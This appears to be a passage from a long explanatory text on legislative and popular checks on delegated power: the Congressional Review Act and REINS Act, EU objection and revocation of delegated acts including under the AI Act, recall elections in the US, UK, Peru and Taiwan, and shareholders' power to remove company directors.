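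Courts have only begun to interpret the ban. The main decision so far is *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025), from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. In 2017 Congress had canceled a Federal Communications Commission rule on internet privacy, part of which required companies to tell customers about data breaches. The commission later adopted a data breach rule for phone companies, and the industry argued that the new rule reissued the canceled part. Two of the three judges disagreed, because they compared the new rule with the whole old rule, which covered far more.

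This reading fits the Act's procedure. Congress can only reject a rule as a whole, so a disapproval doesn't show which parts its members objected to. If Congress canceled a rule with fifty provisions because it disliked two, it would be odd to ban all fifty. But the reading lets an agency reintroduce a canceled rule in pieces, and the Act's supporters can fairly object that this makes the ban easy to avoid.

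Revesz and his colleagues have urged another appeals court to read the ban narrowly too. Agencies still have to plan without knowing whether courts may enforce the ban at all, because the clause on judicial review may bar courts from comparing a new rule with the one Congress disapproved. The Labor Department has never issued another general ergonomics rule, perhaps as much because of the politics of 2001 as because of the ban.

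### The REINS Act

Under the Congressional Review Act, a rule survives if Congress does nothing. The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would reverse this for major rules, which are mostly those that cost the economy at least $100 million a year. Recent versions of the bill would give Congress 70 working days to approve a major rule by joint resolution. Without that approval, the rule would not take effect, although a president could put an urgent rule into effect for 90 days.

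Presidents would gladly sign approvals of their own agencies' rules, but either house could block a major rule by not voting on it, just as either house could block a reorganization plan under the 1984 law.

Requiring Congress to approve major rules would give it much more work. Both houses would have had to vote on each of the 100 or more major rules from the last months of Biden's term. Cramer thinks Congress has a duty to examine such rules. But legislators have little time for technical rules and might approve most of them in batches. In a divided Congress, rules that few people oppose could lapse because one house wanted a concession on something else. The repeal of a rule is also a rule, so a president who wanted to deregulate would need Congress's approval too, unless the bill exempted repeals.

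Members have introduced the bill in every Congress for the last fifteen years. The House has passed versions several times, but the Senate, where a minority can filibuster it, never has. The current version, H.R. 142, will die when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Its chances in the next Congress look poor, because House Democrats have voted against it almost unanimously and their party will control both houses.

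## Objection and revocation in EU law

Lawmakers in the European Union have a version of the power that Congress lost in *Chadha*. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, in which ministers represent the 27 national governments, pass most EU laws together. Many of these laws let the European Commission, the EU's executive, fill in or update the details. Either Parliament or the Council can then block what the Commission writes, or take away its power to write it, without the agreement of the other or of the Commission.

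### What a law can delegate

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law give the Commission power to make rules "of general application" that supplement or amend that law. These rules, called delegated acts, can add a product to a list in the law's annex, for example, but cannot decide the case of a single company. The power to amend is similar to a Henry VIII power, which lets a British minister amend a statute.

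The Commission may change only "non-essential elements" of the law. The treaty doesn't define "essential", but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that lawmakers must make the political choices themselves. This leaves much room for dispute, since many technical choices are also political.

The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The European Commission's *Implementation of Article 290 of the Treaty* (2009), which set out how the Commission wanted the new system to work, gives examples of suitable limits. A law might let the Commission amend an annex only after scientific progress, or forbid it to set a figure above a set threshold.

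### From draft to law

The Commission first consults experts from every member state on a draft. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time and can send their own experts to the meetings. The three institutions agreed on these arrangements in 2016, in a text that appears in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2015)216* (2016).

After adopting a delegated act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council. They normally have two months to object, and either can extend the period by another two. The period begins only when both have received the act in every official language, and the Commission normally sends no acts over Christmas or between mid-July and late August. If neither institution objects in time, the act becomes law. It can take effect sooner if both announce early that they won't object.

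Some laws add an urgency procedure for exceptional cases, such as threats to health or safety. An urgent act applies at once, but the Commission must repeal it if the European Parliament or the Council objects within the objection period. Unlike the UK's urgent regulations, which lapse unless the UK Parliament approves them, an urgent delegated act stays in force if neither institution objects.

To object to a delegated act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection. The Council needs a reinforced qualified majority of at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Any eight governments can therefore block an objection by the Council.

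These thresholds are higher than those for creating the power. On a Commission proposal, the Council can usually pass a law with 15 governments, and Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast if the two institutions agree at first reading, as they usually do. So delegating power is somewhat easier than taking it back, even though the EU has no presidential veto. But either institution can object on its own, while passing a law requires both.

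### Revocation and renewal

Revocation ends the delegation, while an objection stops a single act. If the law allows it, as the standard wording does, Parliament or the Council can revoke a delegation at any time, by the same majority it needs to object. It should warn the other institution and the Commission at least a month before it decides.

Revoking a delegation ends the Commission's power to adopt new delegated acts under it, but acts already in force remain valid.

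The European Commission expected objection to be the usual control and revocation to be reserved for exceptional cases in which the reasons for delegating no longer held. It pointed out in 2009 that revocation lets either the Parliament or the Council undo what they had agreed on together, and it wanted the revoking institution to give its reasons. It also suggested partial revocation, so that lawmakers could withdraw one power and leave the rest in place.

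The 2016 agreement offers three ways to set the duration:

1. The delegation lasts indefinitely.
2. It lasts for a fixed term, usually some years, and renews itself for another term of the same length unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end.
3. It lasts for a fixed term and then ends.

The third option is an ordinary sunset clause. The second, known as tacit renewal, also has a fixed term, but the power continues instead of lapsing if nobody acts. It adds little to the lawmakers' legal powers, since either institution could revoke the delegation anyway. Its main benefit is probably the report that the Commission must write at least nine months before each term ends. The report and the deadline give lawmakers an occasion to think about a power they might otherwise forget.

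The Commission opposed real sunset clauses in 2009. It argued that they would force it to keep proposing new laws just to renew old powers, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. It also argued that lawmakers didn't need them, because revocation has exactly the same legal effects. Both end the power, but a sunset does so without the votes of 20 governments or a majority of Parliament's members, which is a large difference in a system where lawmakers seldom act.

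### Article 97 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, for example, delegates several powers to the Commission. One lets the Commission change the list of "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some in hiring and policing, that must meet stricter requirements. Another lets it change the amount of computing power above which the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk," which brings extra duties for the company that made it.

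Article 97, headed *Exercise of the Delegation*, sets the conditions. Lawmakers last amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added two powers to the list and gave them a separate term.

| | Original powers | Powers added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the five-year term | August 1, 2024 | July 27, 2026 |
| Commission's report due | About November 2028 | About October 2030 |
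| Last chance to oppose renewal | About May 2029 | About April 2031 |
| If nobody opposes it | Five more years | Five more years |

The objection period is three months, and either institution can extend it by three more. This is longer than usual. The same omnibus law gives the Commission power to write AI requirements for machinery, and the objection period for those is two months, extendable by two.

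Suppose the Commission raises the computing threshold tenfold, so that fewer AI models face the extra duties, and notifies Parliament of the change on March 1. Parliament has until June 1 to object, or until September 1 if it asks for more time. If a majority of its members object, the change does not take effect.

Suppose nobody objects, and a year later, after an accident, Parliament decides that the new threshold is too high. It is too late to object, and although Parliament can revoke the Commission's power over the threshold, the higher figure remains in the law because the act that set it is already in force. Revocation would also prevent the Commission from lowering the threshold by delegated act if it changed its mind.

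Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law to bring back the old figure against the Commission's wishes. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but they can't force the Commission to make one. Congress faces a similar difficulty when a president can veto a repeal, but in the EU either Parliament or the Council could have stopped the change alone during the first six months.

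The Commission received this power because computing thresholds go out of date quickly. Revocation would also return the work of updating them to lawmakers, and every adjustment would need an ordinary law, which often takes more than a year. Lawmakers therefore have reason to use the objection period well, and to revoke only when having no delegated acts would be better than having the ones the Commission is likely to write.

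Article 97 has no urgency procedure. If a dangerous new use of AI appeared, the Commission could not add it to the high-risk list immediately and let lawmakers object later. It would have to wait out the objection period or persuade both institutions to say early that they wouldn't object. (Its power to have an AI model withdrawn from the market is separate, and doesn't depend on delegated acts.)

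### How often lawmakers object

Parliament and the Council first gained a veto over some Commission rules in 2006, under a procedure that allowed objections only on certain legal grounds. In December 2009, the Lisbon Treaty introduced delegated acts, which both can reject for any reason. Kaeding and Stack counted the vetoes under both procedures between 2006 and 2016. Under the 2006 procedure, Parliament vetoed eight measures and the Council vetoed twelve. Parliament also vetoed five delegated acts, and the Council vetoed two.

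Kaeding (2017) reports in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* that the Commission submitted 545 delegated acts up to April 2017. Members of the European Parliament formally tried to block 33 of them. Sixteen of these attempts failed in committee, 11 failed in the vote of the full Parliament, and six succeeded. The successful objections concerned subjects including baby food, cadmium in lighting and the EU's list of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

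The Council objected twice, in 2013 and 2014. One objection was about access to the secure service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Governments wanted more freedom to organize their own authorities and were concerned about whether the rules also covered the Commission and EU agencies. The other objection was about the format of data on research spending.

The rate has hardly changed since. According to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, an official review of the 2019–2024 term, Parliament had objected to 16 of the 1,713 delegated acts it had received by July 2024, or just under 1%. It also voted down 15 objections during that term.

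One of the 16 concerned nanomaterials in food. EU law requires the word "nano" on labels for engineered nanomaterials, which are ingredients made of extremely small particles. In March 2024 the Commission proposed a new definition that would have excluded an ingredient if fewer than half its particles were smaller than 100 nanometers. The EU's food safety agency had recommended considering a lower threshold, such as 10 percent, because of doubts about safety. Parliament objected in April by 388 votes to 188, and Parltrack's *Definition of ‘engineered nanomaterials’* (2024) records the act as rejected. Parliament had already blocked an earlier attempt to redefine the term, so an objection doesn't necessarily stop the Commission from trying again.

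In July 2026 Parliament blocked an act on biofuels with 388 votes. The Commission had classed soy with palm oil as a crop whose expansion risks destroying forests and other land that stores a lot of carbon. Soy biodiesel would then have stopped counting toward the EU's renewable energy targets by 2030. According to the European Parliament's *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution* (2026), members complained that the Commission had measured the expansion from 2014 instead of 2008 and had ignored farmers who grow two crops a year on the same field.

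Members did not object to the act's palm oil provisions, but they could only reject the act as a whole. They asked the Commission to keep those provisions in a revised version and to submit it without delay. The Congressional Review Act bars agencies from reissuing a rejected rule in substantially the same form. EU law has no such ban, so lawmakers who support most of an act can reject it without permanently preventing the Commission from adopting a similar one.

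The vote also shows how much attendance matters. HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2026) lists 248 members against the objection, 24 who abstained and 59 who didn't vote. The objection needed 360 votes, a majority of Parliament's 719 members. If 30 supporters had missed the vote, it would have failed with 358 votes for and 248 against.

Members of Parliament can object to rules they find too lax as well as rules they find too strict. In its 2024 objection, Parliament wanted a stricter rule than the Commission had written. In its 2026 objection, it wanted a looser one, and the majority came mainly from the center-right and the parties further right.

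Other prominent attempts have failed. In 2022 two committees backed an objection to an act that classed some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments, but the full Parliament fell short of the 353 votes needed at the time, according to EU Law Live. In November 2025 members rejected objections to a new definition of prohibited weapons, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025).

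Neither Parliament nor the Council appears ever to have revoked a delegation. Parliament's review counts objections in detail and mentions no revocations, although that doesn't prove there were none. Their absence would not be surprising, because revocation gives lawmakers more work and leaves the act they object to in force.

### Why objections are rare

Kaeding thinks much of Parliament's influence comes from the threat of an objection. Objecting is hard for members of Parliament, who have to understand a technical text, win over a committee and assemble a majority of all members, usually within four months. The unelected Commission also dislikes losing to Parliament in public. Both sides therefore have reason to settle privately, and the Commission may drop a provision before anyone proposes an objection.

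Some evidence supports this. Parliament's economic committee set aside time about once a month to discuss delegated acts in public, and its members used the threat of a veto when negotiating drafts of financial rules. Companies and campaign groups told them what to look for. Kaeding also describes two committees that prepared objections, one about animal testing and one about seat belts for children on planes, and withdrew them after the Commission indicated it would make the changes they wanted. But both cases predate delegated acts, and Kaeding says this kind of influence is notoriously hard to observe.

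Lawmakers may also object so rarely because they don't look very hard at delegated acts. *Executive Accountability in Times of Crisis* (Gallinella, 2025) examines about twenty that the Commission adopted in response to Covid-19. Ten used the urgency procedure, and the fastest took effect within two weeks. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected to any of them, even afterward. Gallinella thinks this reflects either great trust in the Commission or what she calls "bureaucratic collusion," a habit, also present in normal times, of letting its acts through. She recommends giving both institutions more resources for scrutiny.

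It is hard to draw conclusions from the pandemic, though. Two weeks leave little time for quiet bargaining, so the threat of an objection probably didn't shape those drafts much. But most of the acts were technical and most lawmakers wanted a fast response, so they might have let the acts through even after reading them carefully.

A low number of objections fits both explanations, so it helps to look at how the institutions behave when they decide which kind of power to give the Commission. Instead of a delegated act, a law can provide for an implementing act, a rule that applies the law uniformly across the EU. Committees of national officials supervise these acts, and Parliament cannot block them. In the 2019–2024 term, Parliament passed 50 resolutions objecting that an implementing act exceeded the Commission's powers, and the Commission was free to ignore all of them.

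The European Parliament reports that in a number of difficult negotiations the Council and the Commission pushed for implementing acts while Parliament held out for delegated ones. Part of the dispute is over the national committees used for implementing acts, which give governments more influence. But all three institutions also seem to think Parliament's veto is worth fighting over, which suggests that it has some effect. Of the 17 objections that reached the full Parliament by April 2017, six passed, so Commission officials have good reason to take seriously any objection that a parliamentary committee is preparing.

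Parliament received 901 delegated acts between 2019 and 2024, about 180 a year. Most delegated acts face no formal attempt to block them; in Kaeding's earlier count, 94 percent did not. In its own review, Parliament complained that the Commission often adopted acts late and then asked it to promise quickly that it wouldn't object. Parliament gave that promise for 36 delegated acts in the term, through three layers of decision-making "under extreme time constraints."

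The Council often spends little time on an act after the Commission has adopted it. In March 2026 its environment working party discussed new rules on carbon removals from land at one meeting and decided there was no need to object or ask for more time, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). Later that month the same group considered a decision on packaging and found "no reinforced qualified majority" for objecting, according to another Council note. That wording suggests that some governments were unhappy with the decision, but too few for the Council to object.

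But governments' experts have seen the draft by then, so governments have already had a chance to complain. One meeting may be enough for the Council if the Commission has dealt with the serious complaints beforehand, so the first explanation seems more convincing for the Council. Parliament depends more on someone pointing out a problem. It probably has real influence over financial rules, which its economic committee follows closely, and over acts that a company or campaign group has warned its members about. The Commission can expect much of the rest to become law with little scrutiny from Parliament.

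## Recall elections

A recall election lets voters remove an elected official before the term ends, usually after enough of them have signed a petition. Congress and the EU's lawmakers, by contrast, mostly try to block decisions or withdraw powers.

Thirty-nine American states allow recalls of local officials, and 19 of those also allow recalls of state officials, according to Ballotpedia's *California Eliminate State Officer Recall Successor Elections Amendment (2026)*. Only four governors have faced a recall vote. Voters removed Lynn Frazier of North Dakota in 1921 and Gray Davis of California in 2003 (Zacks, *Recalling Governors*, 2012). They kept Scott Walker of Wisconsin in 2012 and Gavin Newsom of California in 2021.

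### From petition to vote

The campaign to recall Newsom followed the steps that most American recall laws require. Its organizers first had to state a reason, which could be almost anything. Justia's *California Constitution* states, "Sufficiency of reason is not reviewable."

The organizers of the petition to recall California Governor Gavin Newsom had 160 days to collect 1,495,709 valid signatures, equal to 12 percent of the votes cast for governor in 2018. The California Secretary of State's *Newsom Recall FAQs* gives the timetable. The organizers began collecting in June 2020, and a court later moved their deadline from November 2020 to March 2021 because of the pandemic. They were far short in November, so the petition would almost certainly have failed without the extra four months.

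County officials had verified enough signatures by late April. Voters then had 30 business days to withdraw their names. Only 43 did, which left 1,719,900 signatures, according to NBC Bay Area's *California Gov. Newsom Is Second in State's History to Face Recall Election*.

The election took place on September 14, fifteen months after the organizers started. The ballot asked whether to remove Newsom and who should replace him. If a majority had voted to remove him, the replacement candidate with the most votes, however few, would have served the remaining fourteen months or so of the term. Newsom could not run as a replacement candidate. Voters kept him in office by 61.9 to 38.1 percent.

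### How each rule changes the odds

The UK's Recall of MPs Act 2015 has much stricter grounds. A petition opens only after a court has sentenced an MP to prison or convicted them of making false expenses claims, or after the House of Commons has suspended them for at least ten sitting days. The seat falls vacant if 10 percent of the constituency's registered voters then sign within six weeks. This threshold is fairly low, but voters can't start the process themselves, and breaking campaign promises isn't grounds for recall.

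Where voters can start a recall for any reason, the number of signatures required matters more. Suppose a mayor wins by 550,000 votes to 450,000. A requirement of 12 percent of the votes cast means 120,000 valid signatures, and 25 percent means 250,000. If the organizers approach only people who voted for the loser, they need signatures from 27 percent of them in the first case and 56 percent in the second.

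Some signatures are always invalid. If one in five is, organizers have to collect 150,000 or 312,500. Collecting 150,000 in California's 160 days means getting about 940 a day, while collecting 312,500 in the 60 days Wisconsin allows means getting about 5,200 a day, which takes a much bigger organization. Organizers can also pay collectors. At $5 a signature, the higher requirement adds about $800,000 to the bill, which a rich donor could cover.

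Meeting either requirement does not show that the mayor has lost support, because the organizers can meet even the 25 percent requirement without anyone having changed sides since the election.

The base for the percentage also matters. California and Wisconsin use the votes cast at the last election, while the UK uses registered voters. If turnout was 60 percent, the UK's 10 percent equals almost 17 percent of the votes cast. Newsom's opponents collected signatures equal to 13.8 percent of votes cast. Under a 25 percent rule they would have been about 1.4 million signatures short, although they might have raised more money if they had needed it.

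A removal vote can be harder for an incumbent to win than an ordinary election. Governor Gray Davis of California won his second term in November 2002 with 47 percent, because his opponents split the rest. In the recall eleven months later, he needed 50 percent to stay in office and got 45. He would have lost even if his share of the vote had not fallen. Arnold Schwarzenegger won the election to replace him with 49 percent, in a field of 135 candidates.

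Other rules protect officials from removal by a small but motivated group. Wisconsin bars recalls during an official's first year in office. In Taiwan, a recall removes a legislator only if yes votes outnumber no votes and equal at least a quarter of the district's registered voters. In a district with 200,000 registered voters, a recall with 40,000 yes votes and 20,000 no votes would fail because it needs at least 50,000 yes votes.

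### Wisconsin, Britain, Peru and Taiwan

| Recall | Signatures required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2003: Governor Davis | 897,158 (12% of the last vote) | Removed, 55% to 45% |
| Wisconsin, 2012: Governor Walker | 540,208 (25% of the last vote) | Stayed, 53% to 46% |
| California, 2021: Governor Newsom | 1,495,709 (12% of the last vote) | Stayed, 62% to 38% |
| UK, 2018–2024: six MPs | 10% of registered voters | Four lost their seats, one survived and one resigned |
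| Peru, 1997–2013: more than 5,000 local officials | 25% of registered voters, up to a cap | Voters removed roughly a third |
| Taiwan, 2025: 31 legislators | 10% of registered voters | All stayed |

Walker took office in January 2011 and almost immediately proposed a law that stripped most public employees of nearly all their collective bargaining rights. His opponents could not file a recall petition until he had served a year. They collected 900,939 valid signatures in 60 days, according to Democracy in Action. That was about nine-tenths of the number of votes that Tom Barrett, his Democratic opponent, received in 2010.

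In a Wisconsin recall election, the governor runs against challengers, and voters aren't asked a separate question about removal. Walker faced Barrett again in June 2012 and won by almost seven points, up from almost six in 2010. He raised $30.5 million to Barrett's roughly $4 million (KUER, 2012), which makes it hard to tell how much the result reflected voters' views of the law. In exit polls, most voters said that recalls were appropriate only for official misconduct, so some people who disliked the law may have voted for Walker anyway.

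The UK's system has removed people more reliably. The first petition, in North Antrim in 2018, failed because only 9.4 percent signed, according to the Hansard Society's *First use of the Recall of MPs Act*. The next four passed the 10 percent threshold, and the sixth MP resigned while the petition was open. A recalled MP may stand in the by-election, but only one did, and he lost. The government argued in Parallel Parliament's *Recall of MPs Act 2015* (2025) that six petitions had tested the Act sufficiently, and in February 2026 it said it had no plans to add grounds for recall.

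Prominent politicians can still face the threat of recall under the Act. In August 2026 Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, won back his seat in a by-election after resigning it. Abraham (2026), in *Farage has won Clacton. What happens next?*, noted that an inquiry into his finances had resumed and could still lead to a recall.

Peru has used recall more than any other country. Many of its municipalities are tiny, so the 25 percent requirement can be easy to meet. In a district with 2,000 voters, organizers need only 500 signatures, which a losing candidate's friends and relatives could collect in a few weekends. Even in Lima, opponents forced a vote in 2013 on the mayor, Susana Villarán, and the whole city council. She narrowly survived, but voters removed 22 of the 39 council members.

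In Taiwan, the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and a smaller ally controlled the legislature after the 2024 elections, while the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held the presidency. Civic groups that objected to the opposition's budget cuts and its attempts to expand the legislature's powers organized recalls of 31 KMT legislators. The DPP needed six more seats for a majority, so the recalls could have changed who controlled the legislature. Voters rejected 24 of the recalls on July 26, 2025, and the other seven on August 23. KMT supporters had also tried to recall DPP legislators, but none of their petitions qualified.

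### Who writes the recall rules

The politicians whom voters might recall usually write the rules, and they have an interest in making recalls difficult. Kenya's constitution gives voters a right to recall MPs, but the electoral commission can't hold a recall until Parliament passes a law setting out how. In July 2026 the High Court refused to order Parliament to pass one, on the ground that Parliament was already considering a bill (Kamau, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Petition to Force MP Recall Legislation*). MPs can therefore keep voters from using the right by delaying the law.

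Democrats added California's 30-day period for withdrawing signatures from recall petitions in 2017, when Republicans were trying to recall Josh Newman, a state senator. CalMatters' *Recall drives spark political chaos* (2018) called the recall a partisan maneuver but also criticized Democratic leaders for changing election law to help him keep his seat. Newman lost the recall election anyway, won his seat back in 2020, and then wrote the constitutional amendment that became Proposition 5.

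California voters approved Proposition 5 in November 2026, removing the question about a replacement from the recall ballot. *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5* (Wolffe, 2026) reported a margin of about 52 to 48 percent with 91 percent of the vote counted. A special election will usually fill a recalled legislator's seat, and the lieutenant governor will take over from a recalled governor, according to *Proposition 5* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). If the recall comes early enough in the term, voters will elect a new governor at a later statewide election. Otherwise, the lieutenant governor will serve out the term.

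The old rule was flawed because a replacement could take office with fewer votes than the incumbent received. In 2021 Larry Elder, a conservative radio host, led the 46 replacement candidates with 3.6 million votes. If the vote to remove Newsom had passed by a single ballot, Elder would have become governor even though about 6.4 million people would have voted to keep Newsom.

The change also gives the opposing party less to gain from a recall. If Proposition 5 had applied in 2021, a successful recall would have made the lieutenant governor, Eleni Kounalakis, governor for the rest of the term. She is a Democrat like Newsom, so Republicans might have put less effort into removing him. Republican legislators objected that the change would dilute the power of voters, which is a fair objection when voters want different policies as well as a different governor.

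In 2015, Peru's Congress limited recalls to the third year of the four-year term and abolished the new elections that had followed when voters removed much of a council. Recalls became far less common, probably in part because the people who had lost the last election could no longer use them to force another one.

### Answerable or timid?

The usual argument for recall is that four years is a long time to wait for the next election. Without recall, a governor who breaks major promises in the first month has little to fear from voters until the next campaign, and nothing to fear if they can't run again. If voters can call an election at any time, officials have to keep paying attention to them, so supporters argue that recall can work without anyone losing office.

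The evidence that officials do respond comes from a case involving judges. In June 2016 Judge Aaron Persky sentenced Brock Turner, a Stanford student convicted of sexually assaulting an unconscious woman, to six months in jail. Four days later a law professor announced a campaign to recall Persky. Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso studied whether the campaign affected other judges and describe their results in *Collateral Damage from a Targeted Recall Campaign*, on The Journal of Politics Blog.

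A study compared criminal sentences in six California counties just before and just after the announcement of the campaign to recall Judge Persky. Its main measure, the sentence as a share of the maximum possible, rose by about 30 percent right after the announcement. The study found no such rise when voters removed Persky in June 2018, perhaps because other judges had expected his removal for some time.

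This supports the argument that a credible threat of recall changes what officials do, but it also supports the critics' warning that the campaign would make judges harsher toward people who had nothing to do with Turner. The increase was largest for violent crimes other than sex crimes. Gordon and Yntiso had very few sex crimes in their data, so they can't conclude much about the offense that started the campaign. Their method is also better at detecting a sudden change than at showing how long it lasted.

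The implications for governors and mayors are less clear. Judges are supposed to apply the law even when the result is unpopular, so their fear of voters is clearly a problem. A mayor who drops an unpopular plan because of a recall petition may be giving in to pressure or doing what voters want. The study shows that the threat of recall changes behavior, but whether that is good depends on how independent the official ought to be.

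### Rerunning the last election

Critics also say that recall gives the losers of an election a second try. The American results fit this complaint quite well. Newsom won 61.9 percent in both the 2018 election and the recall. Walker went from 52 percent to 53. Even Davis, who lost, fell by less than three points. Different people turned out each time, so many individual voters may have changed their minds, but the recalls mostly reproduced the earlier divisions.

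Recall elections are expensive. The Newsom recall cost taxpayers about $200 million, and the two sides spent another $100 million on their campaigns, according to Wolffe. Officials facing a recall also have less time for their work because they are campaigning to keep their jobs.

Attempts to use a recall to rerun an election usually fail. Californians have started 182 recalls of state officials since 1913, but only eleven reached the ballot and six removed the official, according to the California Secretary of State. Taiwan's voters kept all 31 legislators who faced recall, so they seem to have distinguished between disliking a legislator and wanting a new election. The complaint that recalls rerun elections is strongest in Peru, where petitions were easy to organize, losing candidates were often behind them, and voters removed hundreds of officials.

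Higher signature requirements can screen out weak petitions, but they don't distinguish voters with a good reason for a recall from those who only want to rerun an election they lost. Wisconsin's requirement was twice as high as California's, and Walker's opponents exceeded it by more than 360,000 signatures. Rules about the successor probably do more to discourage reruns, because they change what the losers can hope to win. Strict grounds for recall, like the UK's, are even more effective, but they rule out recalls over policy.

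### What a recall leaves in place

A recall doesn't reverse anything the official has done. Turner had left jail in September 2016 after three months, and Persky's removal almost two years later did not change his sentence.

Newman's opponents campaigned to recall him because he had voted to raise the gas tax. Voters in his district removed him in June 2018, but the tax stayed in force. A statewide ballot measure to repeal it failed that November.

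Walker's opponents would have faced the same problem had they won, because the collective bargaining law would have remained in force and a Governor Barrett could not have repealed it without the Republicans who controlled the State Assembly. Ohio voters had taken a more direct route a year earlier, when they repealed a similar law in a referendum, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Walker win in Wisconsin tops historic primary day* (2012) noted. The unions got back what they had lost, although Governor John Kasich, who had pushed the law through, stayed in office.

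Sometimes the successor reverses a recalled official's decision. Davis's administration had tripled the state's car tax, which infuriated many Californians, and Schwarzenegger canceled the increase on his first day. The recall did not require this, and he could do it alone only because the decision belonged to the governor's office.

A recall also leaves the powers of the office unchanged. Many of Newsom's opponents were angry about the orders he had issued during the pandemic under a state emergency law. If they had won, Elder would have gained the same powers. He had promised to end mask and vaccine mandates, but the recall would not have stopped him or a later governor from using the powers for something else. California's legislature could have ended the emergency itself by concurrent resolution, without the governor's signature, since *Chadha* doesn't apply to the states. It chose not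 to, and the emergency lasted until Newsom ended it in February 2023.

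## Shareholders' power to remove directors

By default, a majority of a company's shareholders can remove a director at any time and for any reason, a power most voters don't have over their governor. But founders and managers usually write a company's rules before outsiders buy any shares, and those rules often make directors much harder to remove.

### The default rule

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their boards. Section 141(k) of its General Corporation Law lets the holders of a majority of all shares entitled to vote remove one director or the whole board, "with or without cause." Because the majority is of all these shares, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 70 percent of the shares are voted, removal needs the support of more than 71 percent of those shares.

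Section 168 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority of the votes cast at a meeting. Whoever proposes the removal must give the company 28 days' notice, and the director can reply in writing and speak at the meeting. As in the law of agency, the company may still owe damages for breaking the director's contract.

The two countries also differ on who can call the vote. In the UK, shareholders with 5 percent of the votes can make the directors call a meeting. In Delaware, shareholders can call a meeting between annual ones only if the charter or bylaws allow it. They can also remove a director by signing written consents, but many public companies' charters rule this out. Shareholders of those companies may have to wait up to a year for the next annual meeting.

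A Delaware director whose term has expired stays in office until shareholders elect a successor, and most board elections have only one candidate per seat.

### Three votes a share

In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), Britain's highest court let a family company make a director impossible to remove. Mr Faith and his two sisters each owned 100 of the 300 shares in the company, which held a block of flats in north London. The sisters wanted to remove him from the board, but the company's articles gave any director facing removal three votes a share on that question. Faith therefore outvoted his sisters by 300 to 200.

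The sisters argued that the article defeated the statute, an earlier version of section 168. The House of Lords rejected this by four to one. Lord Upjohn reasoned that Parliament had required a majority of votes but had left companies free to decide how many votes each share carried. Lord Morris, dissenting, thought this made a mockery of the law.

Lord Morris seems right about the effect, since Parliament meant to stop companies from writing articles that protected directors from a majority of shareholders. But each sibling had the same protection, and in a family company a seat on the board may be the main reason for owning the shares. Private companies in the UK still use such clauses.

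### Staggered boards

On a staggered board, directors serve overlapping terms, usually of three years, and shareholders elect about a third of them at each annual meeting.

Suppose a company has nine directors, three of whom are elected each year, and an investor who wants to replace them all buys 60 percent of the shares. At the next annual meeting she can replace three, but her directors are still outnumbered six to three. She gains a majority on the board a year later, when she can replace three more. If she buys her shares the day after an annual meeting, this will take almost two years.

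The delay works only if she can't remove the other directors in the meantime. Section 141(k) has an exception for staggered boards, under which shareholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Cause means something like fraud or serious neglect of duty, and a disagreement about strategy doesn't count. In a 2015 case about the oil company VAALCO Energy, a Delaware court ruled that a company that elects its whole board annually can't limit removal to cause.

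She might also try to enlarge the board from nine seats to nineteen and fill the ten new ones, which would give her control at once. A well-drafted charter prevents this by letting only the directors change the size of the board.

Staggered terms offer little protection in the UK, because section 168 applies whatever the company's articles provide about a director's term.

### Poison pills

A poison pill deters anyone from buying a large stake without the board's approval. If a buyer's stake crosses a threshold, often between 10 and 20 percent, every other shareholder gets the right to buy new shares at a steep discount.

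Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder buys 20 of them. The pill then lets the owners of the other 80 shares buy one new share at $5 for each share they hold. If they all do, the company has 180 shares and is worth $1,400, or about $7.78 a share. The bidder's stake has fallen from 20 percent to about 11 percent and lost about $44 of its original $200 value. Bidders almost never trigger a pill deliberately.

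The directors can cancel a poison pill, so a bidder usually tries to persuade the other shareholders to elect directors who will. If the whole board is elected annually, the bidder can do this at one meeting. A pill combined with a staggered board is a far stronger defense, because the bidder has to win two elections a year apart and keep its offer open while other prices change.

Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried this against its rival Airgas in 2010. Airgas had a pill and a staggered board of nine. At the annual meeting in September, shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates and voted out Peter McCausland, the chairman and chief executive. The remaining directors added a tenth seat and appointed McCausland to it.

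Shareholders had also voted to hold the next annual meeting only four months later, in January. The Delaware Supreme Court struck this down because it would have cut the sitting directors' terms short, and Airgas's charter required a two-thirds vote to do that. By December the three new directors had looked at the company's finances and agreed with their colleagues that the offer of $70 a share was too low. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, let the board keep the pill, and Air Products dropped its bid.

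The directors turned out to be right about the price, since another company agreed in 2015 to pay $143 a share. But the shareholders who voted in September 2010 had not been able to decide for themselves whether to sell, and even the directors they elected later sided with the rest of the board.

In 1998 Delaware's courts rejected "dead hand" poison pills, which only the directors who had adopted them, or successors they had approved, could cancel. Such a pill would have made replacing the board pointless.

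### Do staggered boards cost shareholders money?

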